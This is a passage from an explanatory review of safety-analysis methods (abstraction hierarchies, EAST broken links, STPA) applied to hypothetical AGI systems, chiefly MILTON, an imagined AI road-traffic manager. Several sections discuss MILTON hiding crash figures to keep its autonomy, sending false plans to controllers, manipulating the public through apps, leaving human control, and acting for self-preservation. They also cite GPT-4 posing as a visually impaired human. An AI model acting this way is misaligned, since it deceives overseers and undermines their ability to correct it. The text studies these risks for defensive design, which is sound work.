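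Even if the method mainly organises existing worries, it is useful when it makes them specific enough to test. A designer can test whether an AGI might disregard a particular measure while carrying out a particular function, but can do almost nothing with a warning that it might have bad goals. People who build aircraft like The Executor would have to judge whether its list of failures is specific enough for this. The 2022 paper is not open access, but Salmon and colleagues invite readers to email for a copy.

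### Order, timing and likelihood

An abstraction hierarchy does not represent time. A hierarchy for the Airbus that ran off the runway at Warsaw would link the spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes to the function of slowing down on the ground. An analyst who assumed that function had failed would correctly conclude that the aircraft might overrun. But the accident depended on the nine-second delay between the right and left wheels touching down, which the hierarchy cannot show.

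For The Executor, the order of events would affect where to place a safeguard, but the map would show the same failed value whatever the order. If the AGI stopped reporting its plans before it began to disregard civilian casualties, a missing report would be a warning. If it disregarded casualties first, the missing reports would come too late to help.

The map also doesn't include probabilities. The analyst in the crossing study could base the ratings of low, medium and high on a long record of collisions. No such record exists for AGI combat aircraft, so the label "most critical" can express a judgement about how bad a risk would be, but is little guide to how likely it is. A defence department that had to choose between preventing a common navigation error and preventing a takeover by a super-intelligent aircraft would need evidence of likelihood from other sources.

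Salmon and colleagues argued in the crossing study that the method can identify most of a system's failure pathways in advance, provided that the map is exhaustive. Making it exhaustive is hard even for a crossing, where someone can visit the site to check for omissions, and an imagined aircraft can't be inspected at all. Omissions are easy to correct once found, because the analyst only has to add the new item, draw its links and repeat the search. The same procedure suits AI systems that gain new tools after they enter service, provided that the analyst is told about the tools.

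Because the map leaves out who does the work, it also cannot show who could have noticed a failure. In the fog example, police in a control room might know about the stopped car several minutes before MILTON detects it, but that knowledge can prevent a crash only if someone passes it on.

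## EAST: what follows when information does not arrive

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes the people, organisations and machines that do the work and the information that passes between them, all of which an abstraction hierarchy leaves out. An analyst can use it to work out who knows about the stopped car in the fog, who needs to know, and what happens if the message never arrives.

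EAST builds on research into situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. Neville Stanton, an emeritus professor at the University of Southampton who helped to develop EAST, treats situation awareness as a property of the whole system rather than of one person. Stanton (2023), in *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, describes people and machines that each hold different information about a situation and keep it up to date by communicating with each other. Their views must be compatible but need not be identical, and one agent can sometimes make up for what another has missed. On the foggy road, the police have the stopped car's location and MILTON has the speed of approaching traffic, which together are enough information to prevent a crash.

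### Tasks, agents and information

An EAST model consists of three networks, each made up of points (nodes) and the links between them. The task network shows the jobs and how they depend on each other. The social network shows the agents, including machines, and who communicates with whom. The information network shows what the agents need to know and how those pieces of information are related.

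For MILTON, McLean and colleagues identified five broad tasks: operating the road system, monitoring it, operating the AGI, managing the AGI, and managing public relations. These contain 37 smaller tasks. People monitor only the management of the AGI. The social network has 33 agents, including cyclists, police, insurers, cameras, phone apps and MILTON. The information network has 41 items, such as traffic status, crash data, complaints and MILTON's plans.

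The analysts then combine the networks by deciding which of the 41 items should pass along each link between two agents and each link between two tasks. This produces a long table in which every row names a sender, a receiver and one item of information.

Where a system already exists, analysts can take much of this from recordings. Stanton's study of a submarine returning to periscope depth used a transcript of the crew's conversations. It showed nine agents with 29 links between them, and an operations officer who sent 66 messages, more than anyone else. MILTON has no crew to record, so its links represent the research team's judgement about who would need to communicate, and they don't show how often.

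### Breaking the links

Stanton and Harvey (2017), in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, turned these networks into a risk assessment method called "broken links". They wanted an alternative to methods that give the analyst a list of typical human errors. They assume that most, if not all, accidents happen at least partly because information fails to pass between agents or tasks. One of their examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, whose bridge crew did not learn that the bow doors were open. Rasmussen had attributed the same accident to cost and time pressure. Both explanations can be true, but they suggest different remedies. An indicator light on the bridge would supply the missing information but would not reduce the pressure to leave on time.

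The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a link in the social network.
2. List every item of information that should pass along it.
3. Suppose that one item does not arrive, and write down what follows.
4. Propose a way to prevent or limit the harm.
5. Repeat for every other item and every other link, then do the same for the task network.

Stanton and Harvey argue that information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on or use it. Analysts therefore do not break the links in the information network.

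The test case was a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that ships' crews can practise detecting them. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the water precisely, so the pilot has to judge height by eye. The Navy raised the minimum height after a Hawk struck the sea in 2000, and raised it again after less experienced pilots joined the programme.

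The two researchers built the networks from official documents and interviews with an expert on the exercise. They found seven agents with 19 links and ten tasks with 12 links. Blocking each item of information on these 31 links in turn gave 137 risks. Sixteen of them come from the link between the pilot and the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life, because eight items should pass in each direction. For example, if pilots do not report near misses, the duty holder cannot take them into account. The expert confirmed that pilots differ in what they regard as a near miss and therefore in what they report.

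The most interesting result involves two links that seem largely unrelated. If the assessment of risk to life does not lead to a higher minimum altitude, pilots remain in danger. But if the Hawk flies too high to resemble a sea-skimming missile, the ship's crew trains for the wrong attack. Making the pilots safer therefore increases the danger to the sailors. Stanton and Harvey present this as a discovery, although their own interview-based account of the case already mentions the poorer training. The method was useful for recording the trade-off where a decision-maker would see it, but it did not uncover the trade-off.

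Some of the proposed remedies only restate the risk as a requirement. For example, where the risk is that the duty holder does not hear about incidents, the remedy is that pilots must report them clearly. This does not explain why pilots do not report incidents now.

### How the network measures work

EAST analysts also calculate which nodes matter most. In a network of N nodes with one-way links, each node can send a link to N − 1 others, so there can be at most N(N − 1) links. Density is the share of these that exist, or E/(N(N − 1)) for a network with E links. The documentation for NetworkX, a network analysis program, gives this formula for directed networks in *density*.

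The other measures describe single nodes. Distance is the number of links on the shortest route from one node to another. The examples below use MILTON's five tasks.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Density | E / (N(N − 1)) | 15 links among 5 tasks: 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Out-degree centrality | Links leaving the node / (N − 1) | Operating the road system has links to 3 of the 4 other tasks: 3/4 = 0.75 |
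| In-degree centrality | Links arriving at the node / (N − 1) | Managing the AGI receives links from 2 of the 4 others: 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Closeness centrality | (N − 1) / sum of the distances from the node to all others | Operating the road system reaches three tasks in one step and the fourth in two: 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Betweenness centrality | Sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the share of shortest routes that pass through the node, divided by (N − 1)(N − 2) | Operating the AGI has shares that add up to 3, out of 12 pairs: 3/12 = 0.25 |

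Definitions of closeness vary. *Centrality properties of directed module members in social networks* (2008) leaves out the N − 1 and separates distances to a node from distances away from it. MILTON's published scores fit the outward version in the table, which has a maximum of 1. The betweenness formula, from *Centrality*, the manual of the mathematics program SageMath, counts the route from A to B separately from the route from B to A.

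McLean and colleagues call a node "key" if it scores at least one standard deviation above the mean. The five tasks have a mean betweenness of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so the cut-off is 0.19. Operating the AGI passes with 0.25, but managing public relations, at 0.125, does not. Because the cut-off is relative to the other scores in the same network, at least one node usually passes, even in a network where no node matters much.

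The density formula also provides a check on the published figures.

| MILTON's network | Nodes | Links reported | Density by the formula | Density reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Agents | 33 | 546 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Information | 41 | 433 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The task figures agree, and the other two differ only slightly. For the information network, the item scores imply 443 links, which would give exactly the reported 0.27, so 433 is probably a misprint.

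A bigger problem is that the social network has too many links between agents. McLean and colleagues write that it includes only links between MILTON and the other agents. With 32 other agents and two directions, there could be at most 64 such links, but they report 546. If the network had only those links, every route between two other agents would also pass through MILTON, so MILTON would have the highest betweenness and every other agent would score zero. But in the published scores, MILTON falls below the cut-off on all four measures.

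The most likely reading is that the team drew a full network, calculated the measures from it, and then broke only the links to and from MILTON. Consistent with this, every published example of a risk between agents has MILTON at one end. MILTON's scores imply 19 outgoing and 12 incoming links, so the analysis would have covered 31 links and left out more than 500. The exact number of links in the network is uncertain because the degree scores of all 33 agents add up to about 584 links rather than 546.

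A message that fails to pass from the police to an ambulance crew, or from a vehicle maintainer to a driver, could therefore cause a crash on MILTON's roads without appearing in the list. McLean and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such risks and present their results as only a subset of the risks.

Density is also harder to interpret than to calculate. McLean and colleagues take the task network's high density as a sign of tight coupling, in which poor work on one task would damage the others. They also point out that the social network is about twice as dense as those in Lane, Salmon and colleagues' (2019) *Using the Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) broken-links approach*, despite having far more agents. That study looked for ways that police could disrupt a darknet market, a hidden website for illegal trade.

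But density depends on what a team counts as a link. Lane and colleagues worked from screenshots and linked two agents when a step in buying or selling required them to communicate. For MILTON, the team linked agents that it imagined interacting. It linked tasks if they would happen together or in sequence, or if one affected or depended on the other, and few pairs of tasks in road management would meet none of these criteria. Many links can also make a system safer, since they may give a message several routes. As in an abstraction hierarchy, a link can represent either a spare route or an essential one.

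### The 363 risks

McLean and colleagues found 363 risks, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between agents. One of them then coded each risk by the goals or concerns it affected, and a second checked the coding. A risk could have several codes. For example, if MILTON lacks information on the status of connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so this risk is coded under both safety and efficiency. The 363 risks have 488 codes in all.

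| Code | Between tasks | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation by MILTON | 1 | 2 | 3 |

McLean and colleagues state that more than 80 per cent of the risks related to safety and efficiency. The counts for the two codes add up to 315, or 87 per cent of the 363 risks, but that sum counts any risk with both codes twice. The claim therefore holds only if few risks have both codes, and the researchers describe multiple codes as common.

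Most of the safety risks are mundane. Vehicle manufacturers that do not receive crash data cannot use them to design safer cars. A state government that does not receive the data may not notice a new type of crash between autonomous vehicles. Drivers of semi-autonomous cars who do not hear about road conditions may set out on an unsafe trip. A road authority could check for the same gaps in the traffic software it uses today.

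A separate set of codes records whether each risk would stop MILTON from improving, the road system from improving, or both. Of the 141 risks between tasks, 118 would impair MILTON's learning. Of the 222 risks between agents, 58 would impair MILTON's learning and 209 would hold back the road system. MILTON's smaller share in the second group is understandable, since many of the broken links between agents run from MILTON to another agent, and it is the receiver that goes uninformed.

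McLean and colleagues treat the effect on learning as a core finding. An AGI that improves itself from experience needs a record of that experience, and today's records would be poorly suited to this. The researchers note that police crash reports often contain what a prosecutor needs rather than what would help prevent future crashes. MILTON might fill the gaps in such records with the most plausible explanation and act on it even if it is wrong.

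In the task network, MILTON could not meet its goals without extensive monitoring of roads, vehicles and public opinion, so a government that wanted the benefits would face the political question of how much surveillance people would accept. Public relations also scores highly on the network measures, because it is linked to all four other tasks. This only slightly sets it apart in a network of five tasks with three-quarters of the possible links, and operating the AGI is also linked to all four.

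The totals are a poor guide to which risks are worst. Lane and colleagues rated each of their 802 broken links by its effect on the market and judged only 102 (13 per cent) to have a high impact. McLean and colleagues published no such rating, so in their total a freight company without budget figures counts as much as controllers who have lost track of what MILTON is doing.

The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divide the information. MILTON's plans, behaviour, awareness, explanations and "imagination" (its simulations of possible actions) are five separate items that should pass from MILTON to its controllers, and each gives a separate risk to human control. A team that grouped them under "what MILTON is doing and why" would have recorded one risk instead of five for the same system.

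### When MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers

The risk concerning plans shows how the method derives risks from network diagrams. The social network contains a link from MILTON to the AGI controllers, the staff who supervise it. The information network, which covers what anyone in the system knows, contains an item called "AGI plans" with incoming links from 26 of the other 40 items. When the team combined the networks, it decided that MILTON's plans should pass along the link to the controllers. To identify the risk, the analyst then supposed that the plans were not passed on.

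According to the published table, the controllers would be unable to compare MILTON's plans with those it was programmed to follow, so they would not know what it was planning and could not keep an appropriate level of control. The team coded this as a risk of MILTON leaving human control.

The first sign that information is missing might be small. Suppose MILTON decides to send lorries through a town centre from Monday to relieve a motorway. If controllers see the plan on Friday, they can ask about the school on the route. Otherwise, they learn about the change from residents' complaints after the lorries have arrived, when they can reverse the decision but not prevent its first effects. If MILTON made hundreds of such changes a day, controllers might never catch up.

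The entry does not explain why the plans failed to arrive. Perhaps nobody built a screen to display them, or a network fault delayed them. McLean and colleagues also consider the possibility that MILTON withholds information on purpose, for example by hiding crash figures that reflect badly on it, to avoid losing some of its functions or autonomy. A better screen would fix a missing display but would not stop MILTON from withholding information. Stanton and Harvey acknowledge that EAST addresses the consequences of an action more than its causes, so designers need another way to identify the cause.

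McLean and colleagues conclude from risks of this kind that controllers need more than agreement with MILTON about the state of the roads. They also need to know what MILTON is aware of, with access to its data, simulations and plans. The researchers call this "explainable" situation awareness and describe it as a new direction for research. It follows from Stanton's idea that people and machines need compatible views, since controllers cannot tell whether MILTON's view is compatible with theirs if they cannot see it.

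The requirement assumes that MILTON's plans exist in a form people can read. If a plan were spread over thousands of small adjustments to signals, the controllers could receive all of it and not understand it, yet an analyst would record the link as intact.

### Who stands between MILTON and road users

According to McLean and colleagues, MILTON would probably have no direct connection with cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, so it would have to reach them through phone apps, social media and the news. The researchers support this with the network measures, and they worry that MILTON could use the same channels for misinformation and mass manipulation.

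McLean and colleagues write that social media, media and personal apps had the highest closeness of all 33 agents, but in their table the police have the second-highest score.

| Agent | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal apps | 0.84 | 0.054 |
| Police | 0.82 | 0.042 |
| Social media | 0.78 | 0.035 |
| Media | 0.78 | 0.028 |
| Emergency and incident response | 0.76 | 0.036 |
| MILTON | 0.71 | 0.024 |
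| Cut-off for a key agent | 0.76 | 0.030 |

The police and the emergency services have higher betweenness than social media, and the media fall below the cut-off. A police officer at a junction also connects MILTON to a cyclist. A manipulative MILTON might therefore give false information to the police, whom road users may trust more than an app.

*Centralities in complex networks* (2021) explains betweenness as a node's potential control over others, and closeness as independence from their control. On that reading, the apps have potential control over MILTON, which depends on them. A company that ran the most popular navigation app could delay MILTON's warnings, rank them below advertisements or change their wording. To manipulate the public through the app, MILTON would first have to control the app or persuade its owner. A road authority should worry about both possibilities, but the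 network scores more directly support the concern about the company.

The numbers give only limited support to either possibility. Personal apps have the highest betweenness, but on average they carry only about 5 per cent of the shortest routes between other agents. In a network this dense, most messages can take another route. The apps' position also comes largely from the team's description of MILTON, which named apps and social media as its means of reaching people. If a government gave MILTON roadside signs for cyclists and pedestrians, the network would be different.

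### False reports, late reports and unexamined combinations

A broken link represents missing information, so the procedure never requires the analyst to ask what would happen if the information arrived but was false. This is the method's most serious gap for an AGI that might deceive its supervisors. Controllers who receive no plans from MILTON can see that something is wrong and demand them, but they would have no reason to question a convincing false plan.

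McLean and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which GPT-4, an AI model that OpenAI released in 2023, claimed to be a human with impaired vision to get a person to solve an online test designed to keep out machines. The person received the message, but it was false. A system can also pass on false information by mistake. Stanton applied EAST to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian. The car's software detected the pedestrian but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle.

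The boundary between missing and false information is not always clear. If MILTON leaves some crashes out of a monthly report, the controllers receive a wrong total, but an analyst can treat the omitted crashes as missing information. Analysing broken links can therefore reveal some forms of deception. To find the rest, an analyst could go through the same table again, supposing that each item is false instead of absent. Lane and colleagues suggested considering altered information and thought that false messages might do more harm than missing ones. In 2023, Stanton still listed "wrong" information as a possible future development.

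Timing causes a similar difficulty. At Warsaw, the tower passed on wind data that it had received late. The data had been accurate when measured but no longer described the wind that the pilots would meet. A broken links table has no column for delay, so an analyst has to remember to ask about it.

The published analyses also break only one item on one link at a time. In Stanton's account of distributed awareness, one agent can make up for another's loss, so a single break may do little harm. If a camera fails to report a stopped car, for example, the police might still report it. Yet many entries in the MILTON tables go straight from a missing item to an unsafe or inefficient road system, without accounting for other agents that could supply the item. Analysing one break at a time can also miss cases in which two breaks together remove the last source of a warning. Stanton and Harvey recommended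 studying simultaneous failures, which would be especially worthwhile for MILTON because one software fault could stop information on dozens of its links at once.

Only the research team reviewed MILTON's networks and risks, although similar studies have used outside reviewers. An expert commented on Stanton and Harvey's networks as they drew them, and two specialists from Australian criminal intelligence organisations reviewed the analysis by Lane and colleagues. An outside reviewer might have caught the contradiction in the MILTON study over the number of links. Even a well-reviewed model may be incomplete, and Stanton and Harvey consider it impossible to know whether an EAST analysis is exhaustive and sensible to assume that it is not.

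Finally, EAST treats commands and reports alike. "Commands" is one of the 41 items in MILTON's information network, alongside road conditions and complaints, and the analyst breaks its links in the same way. But a command changes what another agent does, and its sender needs the authority to give it. The controllers might receive MILTON's plans complete, accurate and on time, but this would make no difference if they had no authority to overrule them.

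## STAMP and STPA: how control of a system becomes unsafe

STPA starts from commands and the authority to give them, which EAST does not separate from other messages. Suppose the staff who supervise MILTON can take away its authority over vehicles. An analyst using STPA works out when doing so would prevent a crash and when it would cause one.

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson introduced the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and set it out at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

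### Safety as limits that somebody has to enforce

Most accident models describe an accident as a chain of events. Leveson objects that investigators have to choose how to explain each link, and that this choice shapes what they blame. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon named Rozo and typed "R" into the navigation computer. The computer used that letter for a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how they were linked, including a rushed crew that skipped a check, a chart that did not match the computer, and an airline that had not warned its pilots about duplicate beacon names. Each explains the sequence completely, so an investigator could stop at any of them.

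STAMP is built on constraints instead of events. A constraint is a limit on behaviour that must hold for the system to be safe. At a chemical reactor in England, for example, cooling water had to flow whenever the catalyst did, so the control software should always have opened the water valve before the catalyst valve. In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing enforces such a limit well enough. A broken part, a flawed design or a manager's decision can cause this.

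Leveson argues that software has made this way of thinking more necessary. The physical construction of older machines prevented many dangerous actions. Software removes those limits, so engineers have to put back the ones needed for safety.

### Control loops, from parliament to the road

A controller is a person, organisation or program that directs a process. It gives commands, which STPA calls control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, which is its representation of the state of what it controls. A thermostat's process model may hold a single temperature, while an air traffic controller's covers a sector of moving aircraft.

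Leveson takes four conditions for control from earlier systems theory: a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to find out its state. A wrong model can cause an accident even if the other three conditions hold. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was meant to shut down the engines at touchdown. The landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

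People who supervise automation need two models, one of the process and one of the automation. The pilots at Cali knew how to fly the aircraft but did not know how its computer labelled beacons.

Control loops form a hierarchy like the one Rasmussen described, from the legislature down to the machine. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, because its operators need to know what its designers assumed.

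Control loops at different levels also run at different speeds. A safety standard can take years to change, so when technology changes quickly, people at lower levels may have to add to or adapt the rules they receive. A parliament could not respond to a traffic plan that MILTON revises every few minutes, so it could only decide who may respond and with what powers.

### What must not happen, and who can prevent it

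The 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas divides STPA into four steps. The worked example below is invented and does not come from any published study of MILTON.

In the example, MILTON sends connected vehicles instructions on speed, route and spacing. On motorways they travel in convoys, with ten-metre gaps between vehicles. Control room staff can suspend MILTON's authority. Each vehicle then relies on its driver or its own automation, which slows the vehicle in fog to suit what it can detect.

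The first step is to define the losses, the hazards and the constraints. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten hazards, none of which should name a component or use the word "unsafe". "Camera failure" would be a cause, and "unsafe traffic" would leave the danger undefined. Two losses and two hazards are enough here:

- **L-1:** People die or suffer injuries.
- **L-2:** People and goods cannot reach their destinations.
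- **H-1:** Vehicles are too close to other vehicles, people or obstacles to avoid hitting them. [L-1]
- **H-2:** Traffic blocks a road that the emergency services or the public need. [L-1, L-2]

The codes in brackets link each hazard to the losses it can cause. The analyst inverts a hazard to get a constraint, so H-1 becomes "vehicles must stay far enough from other vehicles, people and obstacles to avoid hitting them". A further constraint covers what should happen if the hazard arises anyway: "if vehicles come too close, the system must detect this and prevent a collision". Neither constraint mentions radar or any other device, because naming a solution this early could rule out a better one.

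The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The same information fits in a table.

| Controller | What it directs | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State parliament | Road authority | Laws and funding | Annual reports and inquiries |
| Road authority | Control room staff | Rules for supervising MILTON | Incident reports |
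| Control room staff | MILTON | Goals, limits and suspension | MILTON's plans, alarms and traffic map |
| MILTON | Connected vehicles | Speed, route and spacing | Position, speed and warnings |
| Drivers and on-board automation | Their own vehicle | Steering and braking | Their view of the road, or sensor data |

An entry under "control actions" means only that a way of giving the command exists, not that the command will be obeyed or even received. Pilots sometimes have good reason to disobey air traffic control, and a vehicle might never receive a suspension command.

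Drawing the control structure can expose a flaw before any further analysis. In this example, the staff can see the roads only through MILTON, the system they may have to suspend.

### Six unsafe suspensions

The third step is to find unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas identify four types: a command is missing, is given when it should not be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong length of time. For each unsafe control action, the analyst records the controller, the type, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The context matters most, because designers would leave out a command that was always dangerous.

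| Case | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | U-1: Staff do not suspend MILTON's authority while it is sending vehicles through fog at 100 km/h towards a stopped car | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | U-2: Staff suspend MILTON's authority while it is working correctly and clearing a path for an ambulance | H-2 |
| Too early | U-3: Staff suspend MILTON's authority before the convoys have spread out | H-1 |
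| Too late | U-4: Staff suspend MILTON's authority when the leading vehicles are already too close to the stopped car to brake in time | H-1 |
| Too short | U-5: Staff lift the suspension before MILTON has registered the stopped car | H-1 |
| Too long | U-6: Staff keep the suspension in force after the road is clear, and uncoordinated traffic queues across an ambulance route | H-2 |

In U-2, U-3 and U-6, stopping the AI creates the hazard. The early suspension is the most dangerous of these. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers ten metres in 0.36 seconds, which is less time than a driver needs to react. If MILTON stops managing the gaps and the leading car brakes, the cars behind will probably hit it.

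The last two rows assume that a suspension lasts as long as the staff keep it in force. If the design had separate "suspend" and "restore" commands, neither would have a duration, and the same dangers would come from giving the "restore" command too early or too late. Leveson and Thomas treat an aircraft's automatic brake unit this way. The crew may need to switch it off if the brakes behave abnormally, but doing so is dangerous if the brakes are working and the aircraft needs their anti-skid function.

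Software engineers face a similar problem when they roll back a faulty update by returning to the previous version. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a training exercise from MIT and Google, lists ways this standard remedy can do harm. The older version may have a security flaw or be incompatible with the current database. Engineers may also roll back a version that is causing customers no trouble. None of the exercise's original hazards covered that last case, so it suggests adding the hazard that the service cannot keep to its release schedule. Analysts often have to return to an earlier step in this way.

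Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. U-3 becomes "staff must not suspend MILTON's authority until the convoys have spread out". U-4 becomes "staff must suspend MILTON's authority while the leading vehicles can still brake in time". The two constraints can conflict. If a convoy needs 30 seconds to spread out and will reach the stopped car in 20, staff have no safe time to suspend MILTON's authority, and neither better training nor a faster switch would help. The designers would have to change something else, for instance by widening the gaps whenever fog forms.

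### How a wrong belief or a late report leads to a crash

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas warn against just listing factors such as "sensor failure", because a list doesn't show how the factors combine. A loss scenario should explain how they are causally connected.

The early suspension, U-3, could result from a wrong process model. Staff see that MILTON is driving convoys too fast in fog, and they suspend its authority at once. They believe from their training manual that the vehicles will widen their gaps automatically. This was true until last month, when a manufacturer's update removed the feature. The manufacturer told the road authority, but nobody told the control room. The gaps stay at ten metres, so when the leading car brakes, the cars behind run into it.

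Leveson calls this problem asynchronous evolution, when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. It contributed to the 1998 loss of contact with SOHO, a solar observatory in space, after nobody told its operators about a change to one of their procedures. For MILTON, the scenario suggests a requirement that no update may change how vehicles respond to a suspension until the control room has confirmed that it knows about the change.

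Late feedback could cause the late suspension, U-4. A driver phones the police about a stopped car, and the police send the report to MILTON. To filter out false alarms, MILTON holds each report until a camera confirms it or 90 seconds have passed. No camera can see the car in the fog, so the staff's map shows an empty road for the full 90 seconds. In that time, a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 2.5 kilometres. The staff suspend MILTON's authority as soon as the report appears, but the nearest convoy can no longer stop in time.

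Every part in this scenario works as its designers intended. The delay comes from a rule that is sensible in clear weather, so a faster computer would not help. A suitable requirement would be that police reports go directly to the staff, marked as unconfirmed.

An analyst can use the codes to trace both scenarios to a loss. The manufacturer's update leads to U-3, which leads to H-1 and then L-1. The camera rule leads to U-4, then to the same hazard and loss. An engineer who wants to remove the new requirement on police reports can follow the codes to see that it protects lives. If the road authority later bans convoys, the analyst can find every result that depended on them without repeating the whole analysis.

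### Finding scenarios systematically

Analysts who rely on inspiration tend to stop when they run out of ideas. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, describes a procedure that begins with the four places where a control loop can go wrong. For the missing suspension, U-1, it gives these patterns:

- The staff receive correct information about the danger but do not suspend MILTON's authority.
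- The danger is real, but the information that reaches the staff does not show it.
- The staff suspend MILTON's authority, but the vehicles do not receive the command.
- The vehicles receive the command but do not respond to it.

Combining these four places with the four types of unsafe control action gives a table of 16 patterns for each command. The analyst looks for a solution to each broad pattern and adds detail to a pattern only if they can't find one. For example, a rule that vehicles must slow down if they lose contact with the control room would deal with a tunnel, a radio fault and a jammed signal, so the analyst wouldn't need to describe all three.

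The patterns also help analysts notice correct commands that have no effect, which are easy to forget. In the rollback exercise, Thomas and colleagues describe a service that receives a command to return to an older version but does not carry it out. An engineer has already made an emergency repair by hand, and a protective feature stops the rollback from overwriting it. Similarly, a vehicle might reject a genuine suspension command because its security software wrongly classifies it as an attack.

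Thomas reports that the procedure has found overlooked scenarios in every project that tried it over eight years. It also has more rules and takes longer to teach. The extra scenarios show that the earlier, less formal searches were incomplete, but not how many scenarios are still undiscovered.

A companion method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), applies the same ideas after an accident. Investigators draw the control structure and work out why each controller's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. In the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, operators kept heating a reactor that was already too hot. Leveson explains that they thought it was starting up too slowly, and that their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They and the plant's designers also believed that the liquid in the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had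 supported this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

### The same foggy road under three methods

Analysts using broken nodes, broken links and STPA would notice different things about this motorway. The table gives the likely results if they followed each procedure as published and added no questions of their own.

| Problem | Broken nodes | Broken links | STPA |
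|---|---|---|---|
| Fog stops MILTON from detecting the stopped car | Found, as a failed process | Found if the analyst treats it as missing camera data | Found, as a cause of poor feedback |
| The police report never reaches the staff | Missed, because the map leaves out who knows what | Found | Found |
| The police report arrives 90 seconds late | Missed | Missed | Found |
| MILTON sends the staff a false report | Missed | Missed | Found, as incorrect feedback |
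| A suspension leaves convoys without safe gaps | Found only if spacing is on the map | Missed, because the command arrives intact | Found |
| Emissions rise during a suspension | Found | Found only if a broken link affects emissions | Missed unless the analyst lists it as a loss |
| A cyclist receives no warning of the fog | Missed | Found if the network links cyclists to a source of warnings | Missed unless the control structure includes cyclists |

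The dangerous suspension shows the difference most clearly. An analyst looking for broken links would suppose that the staff's command did not arrive and conclude that the staff had lost control of MILTON. The analyst would then propose a more reliable connection, but that connection would still deliver a badly timed suspension. An analyst looking for broken nodes might identify the loss of MILTON's spacing function, but the map would not show that the same suspension could be safe a minute later.

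Leveson and Thomas list incorrect feedback among the standard causes of a wrong process model, and suggest considering whether an adversary could have tampered with the feedback. Analysts using STPA therefore have to consider false reports, but the method doesn't help them judge whether MILTON would send one.

The other methods cover more of what surrounds the control loop. A suspension would interrupt the record MILTON learns from and affect freight firms, air quality and public trust. An analyst who began STPA with only deaths and blocked roads would have no reason to look for these effects. Broken links is also better suited to finding people who need information but control nothing.

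None of the three methods makes up for ignorance of the system. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships such as the distance between objects. Identifying the danger to convoys depended on knowing that vehicles would travel ten metres apart. An analyst who did not know this could have filled in the "too early" row with something harmless and considered it finished.

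### Too many cases, movable boundaries and no probabilities

Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. Any unsafe command will fit one of the types, but an analyst may still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. Suppose five yes-or-no conditions affect whether a suspension is safe: fog, convoys, an ambulance nearby, drivers ready to take over, and a fault in MILTON. They make 32 possible contexts, or 128 combinations with the four types. With ten conditions, this one command would have 4,096 combinations. Many would be impossible or harmless, but an analyst would still have to work out which ones.

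The handbook recommends starting with a coarse model and adding detail later. A flight crew, for example, can start as a single controller. This keeps the work manageable but can hide problems within the group. If two people in MILTON's control room can each order a suspension, each may wait for the other, and an analyst who has drawn them as a single controller called "staff" will not see this.

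The analyst also chooses the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including anything the designers have some control over. If the road authority's analysts include vehicle manufacturers, they can require vehicles to keep a safe gap without MILTON. This is a much better solution than restricting when staff may suspend MILTON's authority, which is all the analysts can do if they leave manufacturers out and have to treat ten-metre convoys as fixed.

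It can even be unclear who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas rank controllers by authority and goals, so the staff belong above MILTON. But Leveson pointed out in 2004 that software which only gives advice still controls the process indirectly. If the staff approved nearly everything MILTON recommended, the diagram would show their legal authority more accurately than it showed how decisions were made. Leveson and Thomas think such mistakes seldom matter, because an analyst who wrongly labels a command as feedback will still examine it in the fourth step. That is reasonable for a temperature reading, but less reassuring for an AGI that could choose what to report in order to influence the staff's decision.

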